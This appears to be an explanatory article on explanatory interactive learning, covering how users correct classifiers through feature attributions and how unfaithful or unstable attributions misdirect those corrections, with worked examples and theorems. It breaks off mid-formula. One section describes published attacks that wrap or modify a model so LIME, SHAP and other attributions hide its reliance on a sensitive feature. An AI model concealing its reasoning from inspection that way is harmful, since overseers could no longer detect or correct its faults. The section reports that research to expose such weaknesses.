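# Effects of misleading model explanations on users who correct machine learning models

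## How a user corrects a model through its explanations

Explanatory interactive learning is a way of training a machine learning model in which a person sees the model's predictions and the reasons for them, and can correct either. The reasons usually come as a feature attribution, which scores each input feature (a word, a pixel, a column in a table) by its influence on one prediction. When the user marks a feature that should not count, the training procedure changes the model so that it relies on that feature less. If the attribution is wrong about the model, the correction may have no effect or may change the model in a way the user did not intend.

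ISIC19, a public collection of skin lesion photographs, contains pictures with a coloured patch near the lesion. The patch has no medical meaning but is correlated with the diagnosis, so *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) used the collection to test correction methods. Suppose a neural network that sorts these photographs by diagnosis has learned to detect the patch. A doctor who sees only the network's answers will find them right, but a heat map with the patch bright and the lesion dark shows the doctor where the answer came from, and the doctor can then mark the patch as irrelevant. The patch is a confounder, meaning that it accompanies the right answer in the training data without determining it, so a model that relies on it fails wherever the patch is missing.

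Researchers can most easily measure how badly such a model fails when they plant the confounder themselves. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) added a small grey square to a corner of each picture in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. In the training pictures the shade depended on the digit, so every 3 had one shade of grey and every 7 a darker one. In the test pictures the shade was random. Without the squares, their network scored 98% in training and 96% in testing. With them, its training score rose to 99.6% and its test score fell to 55%, so the training score alone would not have revealed the problem.

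### The correction loop

The loop grew out of active learning, in which a program chooses the examples that a person should label, so as to spend the person's time where it helps most. Teso and Kersting (2019), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, added explanations to that routine and called their algorithm CAIPI. One round on the skin photographs would run like this:

1. The program selects a picture from a pool of unlabelled ones, either at random or because the model is unsure about it. This step still attracts new work: Uddin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Select Like Humans*, also take into account whether the model's attention falls on clinically meaningful parts of a scan.
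2. The model predicts a diagnosis.
3. An explanation method computes an attribution for that prediction and displays it as a heat map.
4. The user checks both, and supplies a label, an explanation correction (a statement that a highlighted feature should not count), or nothing.
5. The program adds the user's answer to the training data and retrains the model.

The rounds go on until the model is good enough or the budget runs out.

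The user's action at the fourth step depends on which of three cases applies. If the model is *right for the right reasons*, with the correct diagnosis and the lesion highlighted, the user does nothing. If it is *wrong for the wrong reasons*, the user supplies the correct label, as in ordinary active learning, and leaves the explanation alone. If it is *right for the wrong reasons*, as in the patch example, CAIPI asks the user to correct the explanation, since the label is already correct.

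The scheme is slightly too simple, because a network can base its answer on the right part of the skin and still misjudge it. Teso and Kersting held that a wrong prediction necessarily comes with a wrong explanation. In a later version of the loop, described in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) acknowledge that the explanation may carry some information about why a prediction failed, but they still treat it as wrong.

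A more serious problem with the wording is that Teso and Kersting describe the patch case as one where the prediction is correct "but the explanation is wrong". A heat map that highlights the patch may accurately show what the model relied on, in which case the model's reason is wrong, not the explanation. If the model had ignored the patch, the heat map itself would be wrong, but the user would see the same picture.

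### Where the attribution comes from

Three explanation methods recur in this research. All of them were in use by 2017, and they remain the usual reference points.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. (CAIPI used it; a caipirinha needs limes.) LIME treats the model as a black box and requires only that someone can feed it inputs and read off its outputs. For a photograph, a program first divides the picture into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It then makes many variants of the picture, each with a random selection of superpixels greyed out, and records the model's output for each one. Finally it fits a simple linear model $g$ to those records by minimising

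$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2 .$$

Here $x$ is the original picture, $z$ is a variant, $z'$ is a list of ones and zeros recording which superpixels the variant kept, and $f(z)$ is the output of the model under study. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks as the variant gets further from the original, so the fit describes the model's behaviour near this one picture. Limiting how many superpixels have a non-zero coefficient keeps the result readable, and those coefficients are the attribution. For text, words take the place of superpixels. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy, and found that it relied on words such as "Posting". That word occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. They also noted that a faithful linear explanation may not exist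 where the model is highly non-linear even close to the example.

An input gradient is a list of numbers, one per pixel, that give the rate at which the model's output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Pixels with large values appear bright on the map. One backward pass through the network computes the whole list without any variants of the image, so the method is much faster than LIME, but it works only for models whose output varies smoothly enough to differentiate. Ross and colleagues, who built their correction method on these gradients, note that they can be small everywhere when an example lies far from the boundary between two classes, and the map then gives little information about which features matter.

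Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, applies to convolutional networks, the kind of image model that passes a picture through successive layers of pattern detectors. The last such layer holds a stack of feature maps, each a small grid that records where in the picture some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM gives each map $A^k$ a weight for the class $c$ in question, and then adds the maps up:

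$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Bigr).$$

Here $y^c$ is the network's score for the class, $i$ and $j$ index the grid cells, and $Z$ is the number of cells. The weight $\alpha_k^c$ is thus the average effect of map $k$ on the score. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, because Selvaraju and colleagues wanted to show only the regions that raise the score. In the networks they used, the result was a 14 by 14 grid, which the program stretches over the full picture. Friedrich and colleagues found that this stretching prevents a precise reading. When a bright blob covers both a small patch and the edge of the lesion beside it, a user cannot be sure which to correct.

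Even a sharp attribution map shows only where the evidence for a prediction is, not which of its properties the model used. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an attribution that highlights a red sports car. The prediction might depend on there being a car, on its being a sports car or on its being red. A user who corrects the location has to guess which property mattered.

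### Two ways of using a correction

Once the user has marked the patch, the training procedure has to turn that mark into something a model can learn from. CAIPI does it with new data. In Teso and Kersting's notation the correction is a set

$$C = \{\,j : |w_j| > 0 \ \text{and the user believes component } j \text{ to be irrelevant}\,\},$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of component $j$ in the LIME explanation. For every component in the set, the program makes $c$ counterexamples: copies of the picture in which that component is altered and everything else, including the label, stays the same. It can fill the patch with random values, give it some other colour, or paste in what appears at that spot in another training picture of the same class. The correction therefore adds $c$ times $|C|$ pictures to the training set, all with the same lesion and the same diagnosis and with different patches.

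Teso and Kersting explain why this works with a linear classifier. The classifier's score is $w_1\phi_1 + w_2\phi_2 + b$, where $\phi_1$ measures the lesion, $\phi_2$ measures the patch and $b$ is a constant. They use a max-margin classifier, which is trained to keep every example at least a fixed distance on the correct side of the boundary. Suppose two counterexamples sit exactly at that distance and differ only in the patch, which has the value $a$ in one and $a'$ in the other. Their scores are equal, so subtracting one from the other gives $w_2(a-a')=0$. This means $w_2$ must be zero and the classifier ignores the patch. Deep networks don't have this guarantee, but counterexamples still push them to ignore irrelevant features. In a test on clothing pictures with planted corner squares, one counterexample per picture raised accuracy from 48% to 82%. The method works with any model and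 any explanation method, but it requires a larger training set.

The other route leaves the data alone and changes the quantity that training minimises. This is the right-reasons loss of Ross and colleagues:

$$L = -\sum_{n}\log p_n(y_n) \;+\; \lambda_1\sum_{n,d} A_{nd}\,g_{nd}^{2} \;+\; \lambda_2\lVert\theta\rVert^2, \qquad g_{nd} = \partial s_n/\partial x_{nd}, \qquad s_n = \sum_k \log p_n(k).$$

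Here $n$ runs over the training examples, $d$ over the input features and $k$ over the classes. The model gives class $k$ the probability $p_n(k)$ for example $n$, whose correct class is $y_n$, and $x_{nd}$ is the value of feature $d$ in that example. The sum of the logarithms of the probabilities for all classes is $s_n$, and the gradient $g_{nd}$ is the rate at which $s_n$ changes with feature $d$. $\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squares of the model's parameters. The table $A$ records the user's corrections as zeros and ones, where $A_{nd}=1$ means that feature $d$ should not matter for example $n$. The first term is the ordinary penalty for wrong answers, and the last is a common way to keep parameters small. The middle term adds up the squared gradients for the features the user has marked. It is large when the model's output is sensitive to those features, so training reduces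 that sensitivity. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance between the three terms. Ross and colleagues mostly used 1,000 for $\lambda_1$, which brought the first two terms to a similar size.

They penalised irrelevant features instead of rewarding relevant ones because nobody knows in advance how large a relevant gradient should be. In a small experiment, they made tiny colour images for which two different rules, one about the corner pixels and one about the top row, always gave the same answer. Their network learned the corner rule every time they trained it. When they marked the corners as irrelevant in $A$, it learned the top-row rule instead. The correction therefore added information that no number of labels from that dataset could have provided.

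Schramowski and colleagues combined both routes in one algorithm and moved the penalty from the input pixels to the last convolutional layer, which Grad-CAM uses. They tested it on images of diseased sugar beet leaves and on photographs of horses that a network had recognised by a source tag in the bottom left corner.

### Faithful, plausible and correct

These methods assume that explanations faithfully describe what a model does. Ross and colleagues reason that if they do, forcing the explanations to agree with expert knowledge should also bring the model's behaviour into line with that knowledge. Friedrich and colleagues assume for their comparison that the explanation methods are correct, but add that whether they are is still an open question in the field.

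The earliest system that let users correct a model through its explanations was EluciDebug, which Teso and colleagues describe as the prototype for the approach. It sorted email with a simple probabilistic classifier, showed users which words counted and how much, and let them adjust the numbers. Those numbers were the model's own parameters, so there was little doubt that the explanation matched the model, and changing a number changed the model. With a neural network, a separate procedure computes the attribution, and the user sees only that procedure's output.

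Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation "reflects the true reasoning process of the model". They distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. Neither implies the other. For example, a heat map centred on the lesion looks convincing to a doctor whether or not the network used the lesion. They warn that when an explanation has legal consequences, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case. The same concern applies to correction, because a user has no reason to challenge a map that looks right.

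Faithfulness is also separate from whether the model's reasons are good. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by the researcher Camburu that distinguishes an accurate account of how the model decided from a valid argument for the answer. A map that highlights the patch can accurately show how the model decided without giving a valid argument for its answer.

Applying the definition requires a test. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a paper on the explanations that language models give for their own answers, proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. In the case of the skin photographs, a doctor who has seen the map highlight the patch would predict that covering it changes the diagnosis. If the diagnosis stays the same across many photographs, the map was misleading.

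A user's situation can be classified by whether the model uses a feature and whether the explanation shows it.

| | Explanation shows the feature | Explanation does not show the feature |
|---|---|---|
| **Model uses the feature** | Faithful. If the feature is a wrong reason, the user sees a real fault and can correct it. | Unfaithful: an omission. If the feature is a wrong reason, the fault stays out of sight. |
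| **Model does not use the feature** | Unfaithful: a false alarm. The user may correct a fault that the model does not have. | Faithful. There is nothing to correct. |

An explanation can also misstate a weight, for instance by showing the patch only faintly when the patch determines the model's answer. This case falls between the two upper cells, and in practice it is close to an omission if the user overlooks the faint mark. Omissions are a particular problem for CAIPI because, by the definition of $C$, a component can enter the correction only if the explanation gives it some weight.

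An explanation can omit features that the model uses. Ross and colleagues trained a network on a table that combined measurements of iris flowers and breast tumours. Its average test accuracy fell from 92% to 81% when they removed the flower columns from the test data, so the network was clearly using them. Yet LIME identified only one important feature, a tumour measurement. A cancer specialist would have found nothing to object to in that explanation. Ross and colleagues suggest that LIME may do unusually badly on tables of continuous numbers, and input gradients did reveal the flower columns on the same data.

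Researchers in the field have themselves raised concerns about what this means for people who make corrections. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, observed that explanations early in training can be arbitrarily bad and may confuse the user, and they recommended withholding them for the first rounds. That advice deals with a poor model, whose explanations might still be faithful to it. By 2019 Teso was presenting work titled "Toward Faithful Explanatory Active Learning", according to the University of Kassel's programme for a workshop on interactive learning. In 2022 Teso and colleagues stated the problem in full. They argued that a bug revealed by an unfaithful explanation may be an artefact of the explanation, and that asking a user to fix it is deceptive, gives the learner no information and wastes the user's effort. They did not expect the problem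 to go away entirely, since a faithful explanation of a large model may be too slow to compute and too complicated to read.

Misleading explanations may cause four harms. Users who correct a feature and see nothing change may lose their sense of control, the belief that their corrections alter the model as they intend. Explanations that omit features the model uses can lead to over-trust, since a poor model looks sound when its explanations show only respectable features. False alarms, which name features the model never used, can draw corrections towards those features while the model's real faults remain. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reports that LIME's attributions for the same input vary from run to run. Such variation may make learning unstable, because the user may then give the model contradictory corrections.

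## What a correction does when the explanation is wrong about the model

A false alarm and an omission in an explanation make a correction go wrong in different ways. The examples below show how, using models with one or two weights and numbers invented for illustration.

### When the explanation shows an unused feature

Suppose a classifier sorts 100 skin photographs into benign and malignant by the score

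$$f = 2x_1 + 0x_2 .$$

Here $x_1$ is 1 if the photograph contains a coloured patch and −1 if it does not, and $x_2$ is coded the same way for a ruler. The logistic function turns the score into a probability that the lesion is benign, $p = 1/(1+e^{-f})$. In 88 of the photographs the patch agrees with the label, so benign lesions have a patch and malignant lesions do not. In the other 12 the reverse is true. Training on these photographs gives the patch a weight of about 2, because $1/(1+e^{-2})$ is 0.88. The patch is the confounder, and the model ignores the ruler, which adds no information once the patch is known.

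If the explanation attributes the prediction entirely to the ruler, it raises a false alarm about the ruler and omits the patch. The user knows that rulers have nothing to do with the diagnosis and marks the ruler as irrelevant.

A correction made through a right-reasons loss changes no weights if the ruler's weight is already zero. In a simplified version that penalises the slope of the score, the penalty on the ruler is $\lambda w_2^2$, where $w_2$ is the ruler's weight. Both the penalty and its derivative $2\lambda w_2$ are zero when $w_2$ is zero, however large $\lambda$ is. If the ruler had a small weight, say 0.1, and the explanation exaggerated it, the penalty would shrink that weight and leave the patch's weight of 2 unchanged.

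Counterexamples make the model worse, because each copy with an altered ruler keeps the patch and the label. Under the logistic loss, a photograph with label $y$ (1 for benign, 0 for malignant) changes the patch's weight by $(y-p)\,x_1$ times the step size. For a benign lesion with a patch, $(y-p)\,x_1 = (1-0.88)\times 1 = 0.12$, so each copy raises the weight by about 0.12 times the step size. In the original data, 88 such increases balance 12 decreases of 0.88 from malignant lesions with a patch. The copies upset this balance because CAIPI collects explanation corrections only when the prediction is right, and this model is right exactly when the patch agrees with the label. The 12 malignant photographs with a patch therefore get no copies.

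The table gives the patch weight at which training would settle if the user corrected all 88 photographs and the program filled in the marked feature at random. The weight starts at 2.0.

| Feature that the explanation shows and the user marks | Right-reasons loss, $\lambda=1$ | One counterexample per photograph | Three counterexamples per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ruler, which the model does not use | 2.0 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
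| The patch, which the model does use | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

The user who marked the ruler has therefore made the fault worse. With three copies each, the patch agrees with the label in 352 of 364 photographs, or 97%, up from 88%. In a richer model, the copies would also reinforce any valid features in those photographs, but the patch would still gain on them. For example, a property of the lesion that gave the right answer 95% of the time, with or without the patch, would be a better predictor than the patch before the correction but a worse one afterward.

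The bottom row is the faithful case, where experimental results match the arithmetic. In the clothing pictures with planted corner squares, the corrections always targeted the squares that the network was relying on. Schramowski and colleagues report that test accuracy reached 85% both with three counterexamples per picture and with the right-reasons loss. Accuracy on the training pictures fell from 97% to between 89% and 93%, as expected when a network stops using a shortcut.

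No common attribution method would be this wrong about such a simple model. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) note in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that most methods describe linear models correctly, but they mention an exception that two earlier groups found in SHAP, a widely used attribution method. SHAP adds the features one at a time, records how much each one changes the expected output, and averages over the possible orders. Its conditional version uses known features to estimate unknown ones, so it can give a large score to a feature that the model ignores. Suppose that patches and rulers have a correlation of 0.9 and that a photograph contains both. If SHAP adds the ruler first, the expected score rises from 0 to 1.8, because a ruler usually means a patch. If it adds the patch first, the ruler adds nothing. Averaging the two orders gives the unused ruler 0.9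 of the total score of 2 and the patch 1.1. A user who saw both would probably mark both, and the half of the correction aimed at the patch would work. A user whose screen had room for only a few features, or who knew about rulers and had no opinion on patches, could get the result in the top row of the table.

A quick check of whether the copies change the model's output would catch most of these errors. In the ruler example, the model gives the same output for every copy as for the original, which shows that it was not using the ruler. In a footnote on efficiency, Teso and Kersting suggest generating only those counterexamples that influence the current model. They left the idea for future work, but a program that used it would have discarded all the misdirected copies.

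### When the explanation hides a used feature

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a very small example of an omission:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x).$$

Let $x$ be the strength of the patch, with 0 for no patch and 2 for a strong one. The output $f(x)$ rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. The patch accounts for the whole output at $x=2$, since $f(2)-f(0)=1$. But the curve is flat at that point, so the gradient is 0 and a gradient map leaves the patch dark. This is usually called saturation.

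*Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) points out that Input×Gradient, a common variant that multiplies the gradient by the value of the feature, also gives 0 at $x=2$. On a photograph without a patch, the gradient is 1 but the value is 0, so the product is again 0. If every patch in the collection is strong, this method will not reveal the patch in any photograph.

The user therefore sees nothing to correct. If the user suspects the patch and marks it anyway, a gradient penalty at that point is $\lambda\cdot 0^2$, and training cannot use it to change the model. For example, if the model is $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-wx)$ with $w=1$, the slope at $x=2$ stays at zero until $w$ has fallen below one half, so small changes to $w$ do not affect the penalty. A counterexample, which is a copy with the patch removed and the label kept, would do better because the model outputs 0 where the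 target is 1, and the error is large enough to force a change. Counterexamples can do damage after a false alarm, where the penalty does nothing, but unlike the penalty they still work on a saturated feature if somebody thinks to mark it.

Sundararajan and colleagues turn the example into a requirement they call Sensitivity(a). If an input differs from a neutral baseline, such as a black image, in only one feature, and the prediction differs too, that feature must get a non-zero attribution. A second requirement, Sensitivity(b), is that a variable the function does not depend on must get zero attribution. Gradients violate Sensitivity(a), and Sundararajan and colleagues observe that in practice this causes gradients to focus on irrelevant features. An explanation that omits a relevant feature can therefore also highlight an irrelevant one.

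Their own method, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input and multiplies the result by the distance:

$$(x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x'+\alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

In the example, the slope is 1 from 0 to 1 and 0 from 1 to 2. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, which is the right answer.

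When two features interact, Integrated Gradients can still miss one of them. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss $f=\min(x_1,x_2)$ with a baseline of $(0,0)$ and an input of $(1,3)$. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is smaller than $x_2$ all along the line from the baseline to the input. A Shapley method, the family to which SHAP belongs, gives each feature half. They call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective, but it matters a good deal to a user who corrects models. If $x_2$ is the patch, Integrated Gradients gives it a score of zero even though removing it takes the output from 1 to 0.

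Saturation also points to a broader weakness of gradient penalties, which is that they act only at the training examples. For example, suppose a model computes $f(x)=3x^2-2x^3$, where $x$ is 0 without a patch and 1 with one. Its slope, $6x-6x^2$, is zero at both values, so the gradient penalty is zero on every training photograph even though the output depends entirely on the patch.

In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) prove a version of this for a regression with two features, the second of which is a shortcut. They draw the function from a Gaussian process, a standard way of describing random smooth curves, and require its slope in the shortcut direction to be zero at every training point. The output still changes with the shortcut by at least a certain amount, and this lower bound is small only if the functions are very smooth. The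 proof does not cover neural networks, but a three-layer network behaved the same way on a two-dimensional toy problem. With the gradient penalty alone, its decision boundary ran parallel to the shortcut axis at each training point and curved in between. The boundary straightened only when they added a strong penalty on the size of the weights.

Their remedy resembles counterexamples. During training, a program searches for the change to the marked region that would hurt the prediction most, or computes a bound on how much such a change could hurt it, and the training procedure penalises that harm. On digits placed beside a colour block that revealed the label, ordinary training reached 15% average accuracy in a test with misleading blocks. The gradient penalty reached 72.5%, the method that computes a bound reached 68%, and the two combined reached 97%. The marks came with the data and were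 correct, so user error does not explain why the gradient penalty did worse on its own.

### When the correction suppresses something valid

A misdirected mark can fall on a valid feature that the model has not yet learned to use, as well as on an irrelevant one. For example, if a blurred Grad-CAM highlight covers both the patch and the edge of the lesion, the user may mark the whole bright area.

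Let $x_2$ now stand for an irregular border, coded so that it always gives the right answer, while the model still has $f=2x_1+0x_2$. Marking the border changes nothing at first, since its weight is zero. The cost appears later. Suppose someone removes the patches from the data and retrains. Every photograph now pushes the border's weight up by 0.5, and without a penalty the weight would keep growing, since the feature never fails. If the old correction is still in force with $\lambda=1$, the weight stops where

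$$\frac{1}{1+e^{w_2}} = 2\lambda w_2 ,$$

which is at about 0.22. The model then gives the correct label a probability of only 55%. Counterexamples that fill in the border at random would interfere in a similar way, because they add photographs in which the border no longer agrees with the label.

A simulation by Teso and Kersting shows how strongly corrections can steer a model between two valid rules. They reused the tiny colour images of Ross and colleagues and chose either the corner rule or the top-row rule as the target. A program marked a pixel as irrelevant if LIME highlighted it but the target rule did not need it. The model was a linear classifier that favours solutions with few non-zero weights, and without corrections it tended towards the top-row rule, which involves fewer pixels. When the target was the corner rule, corrections moved the model clearly towards it. A variant without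 the preference for few weights hardly responded to corrections. Since the explanation determines which pixels the user can mark, an inaccurate one could steer the model just as strongly away from the rule the user wants.

Even correct marks have some of this side effect. Heo and colleagues measured how sensitive their digit network was to the colour block and to the digit. The gradient penalty reduced sensitivity to the block almost to zero, but it also reduced sensitivity to the digit, so the block still had about a quarter of the digit's influence. With the bound-based method, the block had about one twentieth of the digit's influence.

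In Heo and colleagues' tests on the skin photographs, the gradient penalty raised accuracy on benign lesions without a patch from 56% to 67% but lowered accuracy on cancers from 80% to 63%. Some of that drop was expected, because cancers in this collection never have a patch, so a model that relies on patches can classify them correctly just because the patch is missing. But adding the worst-case search to the penalty gave 70% on both groups, which suggests that about seven points of the loss on cancers were avoidable. Heo and colleagues attribute such losses to the excessive smoothness that the penalty imposes.

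### How much any attribution method can reveal

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no method in a popular family of attribution methods can end all of these failures. Methods in this family are both *complete* and *linear*. A complete method produces scores that add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a baseline. When a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a linear method scores every feature by its own function alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

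The proof treats the user's question as a statistical test. The user looks at the attribution and decides whether the model's output depends on a feature near the example in question. Sensitivity is the probability of answering yes when the output does depend on it, and specificity is the probability of answering no when it does not, each taken for the least favourable model. Someone who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin gets one half on both. The theorem is that, for every rule by which a user might read the attribution,

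$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity},$$

so that no rule can guarantee better results than guessing.

The result assumes that the feature can vary within some interval around the example, and that the baseline includes values outside the region the question is about. It also assumes that the class of possible models includes piecewise linear functions with the relevant local behaviour, which is true of neural networks of moderate size.

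With a single feature, completeness fixes the attribution as $f(x)$ minus the average of $f$ over the baseline. Changing the function far from $x$ changes this average without changing the function's behaviour near $x$. A model that is flat around $x$ can therefore have any attribution, and a model that is steep there can have an attribution of zero. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the same construction works with many features.

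The theorem concerns changes of limited size around one example, such as making the patch slightly paler, but a user who marks a patch may care more about what would happen if it were gone. Integrated Gradients measures the effect of removing the patch exactly if the patch is the only thing that differs from the baseline. In a real photograph everything differs from a black image, and the $\min$ example shows what can go wrong then. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients are perfectly reliable for sufficiently small changes. Gradients do better than the complete methods on such changes, but they give no guarantee about removing the patch.

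The theorem also describes the worst case, and attributions might be more reliable on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. For each, they trained ten networks, varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, and compared the actual effect with the attributions. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing on almost all the datasets. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. The image tests varied single pixels, whereas users mark whole regions, so the results may understate how well attributions work for a patch of hundreds of pixels.

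A direct approach does work: change the feature and see what the model does. For a model whose output cannot change faster than $L$ times the change in the feature, $n$ random trials within a distance $\delta$ detect an effect of size $\varepsilon$ with a probability of at least

$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n},$$

and never raise a false alarm. With $L=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, five trials are enough for a 92% chance of detection. The number grows exponentially with the number of features under test, and Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000 for ten pixels.

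Confounders often go together. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are collinear, meaning that one can nearly be computed from the others, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete (leaving no pair undecided) at once. The proof, which a computer has checked in the proof language Lean, assumes only the Rashomon property, roughly that equally good models exist which rank the features differently. Suppose that one model relies more on the patch than on the ruler, and an equally accurate one does the reverse. A ranking that stays the same for both must be wrong about one of them. A correction loop retrains the model after every answer, so the model may well move from one to the other. The user then gets either a changing explanation, which causes its own trouble for the learner, or one that is sometimes false.

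### Models that hide a feature on purpose

Theorems of this kind show that misleading pairs of model and explanation exist, and two groups of researchers have built some. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019) exploits the fact that both methods probe a model with altered inputs, which tend to look unlike real data. The attack wraps a biased classifier in a second layer that lets it decide real cases, in some of the experiments by race alone, but produces harmless behaviour on altered inputs. LIME and SHAP then describe the harmless behaviour. Standard implementations of the two methods did not flag race as an important feature in any of the test cases.

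*You Shouldn't Trust Me* (Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues, 2020) shows how to modify a trained model so that many popular attribution methods no longer reveal its use of a sensitive feature. The model's accuracy hardly changes.

Both attacks require someone who controls the model and has a motive to deceive, and neither shows that ordinary training produces such models. But they show, in trained models as well as in theory, that an explanation can show no sign of a forbidden feature even when the model relies on it completely. Correction can produce the same mismatch without any intent to deceive, because a right-reasons loss trains a model until the attribution on the marked features looks acceptable. With the curved boundary that Heo and colleagues obtained, the attribution no longer showed the dependence at any training point, but the dependence remained. A user who inspected only those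 points would have concluded that the correction had worked.

### Whether such corrections are wasted

Teso and colleagues called such corrections deceptive, uninformative and wasteful. The worked examples support the first description, though deception in this sense requires no bad intention. The program prompts the user to repair a fault that does not exist, and in the ruler example it also hides the real one.

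"Uninformative" accurately describes a gradient penalty on a feature with zero weight, which leaves the model unchanged. The word understates the harm done by counterexamples, which raised the patch's weight from 2 to 3.4, and by the penalty that kept the model from learning a valid border. But a correction can also have some value as a precaution. A user who marks the ruler is right about skin lesions, even if the ruler has nothing to do with the model's current fault. If a later correction stops the model from relying on the patch, the model might turn to the ruler as the next best shortcut. The earlier mark would prevent that, provided that the program stores it as a lasting penalty and the feature really is irrelevant.

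When an explanation wrongly shows the model relying on a ruler and the user corrects it, a right-reasons loss applies the correction exactly, but the model does not change. If the explanation method makes the same mistake in the next round, it highlights the ruler again, and the user has good reason to think that the program ignored the correction. This could discourage further corrections. Teso and colleagues repeat a design principle from EluciDebug that a system should always honour feedback, since people who see it disregarded may stop giving any.

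Teso and colleagues accept some unfaithfulness for the sake of readability and speed, since repeated delays drive users away. This is a fair defence of small omissions and rough weights, but a weaker one of the errors that did the damage in the examples. Readability can justify showing fewer features, but not showing one that the model does not use or leaving out the one that decides the answer. Speed is a better justification, since the faster methods tend to rely on approximations, which can cause both errors. But checking a single marked feature takes much less computation than producing a faithful explanation of the whole model. The program has to alter that feature a few times and run the model on the results, and LIME already runs the model on many altered variants of every picture it explains. The check would stop most false alarms before the correction reached the training data. It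 would not find omissions, because the user has to mark a feature before the program can test it.

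## How unstable explanations make learning unstable

An explanation that highlights the same wrong feature in every round at least leads to consistent corrections, but LIME can highlight different features in different runs for the same model and photograph. According to *Green LIME* (2025), this instability is the most frequent criticism of the method.

### Why repeated runs disagree

Each LIME run fits its linear model to a new random sample of altered inputs. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) points out that this can produce a different explanation each time. For tables of numbers, LIME also sorts the values into bins and later draws a random value from within a bin, which *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) lists as a separate source of randomness.

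Limiting how many features an explanation can show makes this instability worse. LIME often enforces the limit with LASSO, which adds features one at a time, each time choosing the one most strongly correlated with what the previous features leave unexplained. If two candidates are almost equally correlated, a slightly different sample can reverse the choice, so the explanation shows one feature instead of the other even though neither correlation has changed much.

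*S-LIME* (Zhou, Hooker and Wang, 2021) measured how often this happens. The researchers trained a random forest of 500 decision trees on measurements of breast tumours and had LIME explain one prediction 100 times, with 1,000 altered inputs per run and five features per explanation. Only three features appeared every time, and their order varied. In a set of 20 runs, pairs of runs agreed on the top feature 61% of the time. For a neural network that predicted sepsis from 600 inputs (25 measurements at 24 points in time), agreement on the top feature was 37% for one patient and 31% for another. The researchers also tested a formula for which they could calculate the correct feature ranking. The runs disagreed only at the two places in the ranking where a pair of features had nearly equal influence.

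Explanations of text classifiers can also be unstable. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) compared explanations of a film-review classifier at different sample sizes. Below about 4,000 samples, small changes in the sample size produced significantly different explanations.

### A near tie between two features

Suppose a skin lesion model uses both the coloured patch and the border of the lesion. A very long LIME run would give the patch a score of 0.30 and the border 0.25. An ordinary run estimates each score with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 0.10. The difference between the two estimates then has a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.10^2+0.10^2}\approx 0.141$, so the border ranks first with probability

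$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{0.05}{0.141}\right)\approx 0.36,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two runs disagree about the top feature with probability $2\times 0.36\times 0.64\approx 0.46$. Averaging several runs shrinks the error by the square root of their number.

| Runs averaged | Border ranks first | Two such averages disagree | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 46% | 1× |
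| 10 | 13% | 23% | 10× |
| 25 | 4% | 7% | 25× |

Teso and Kersting ran into this problem when they built CAIPI. They report in a footnote that running LIME ten times and keeping the features it selected most often improved stability substantially. But counting selections ignores the sizes of the scores. In the example, the border would still come out on top about 19% of the time if the program chose the feature that ranked first in the most runs, against 13% if it averaged the scores from the ten runs.

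Zhou and colleagues let the program decide how many samples it needs. Before LASSO adds a feature, the program checks whether the leading candidate's estimated correlation $\hat c_1$ exceeds the runner-up's $\hat c_2$ by enough:

$$\hat c_1-\hat c_2 > Z_\alpha\sqrt{\frac{2\hat\sigma^2}{n}} .$$

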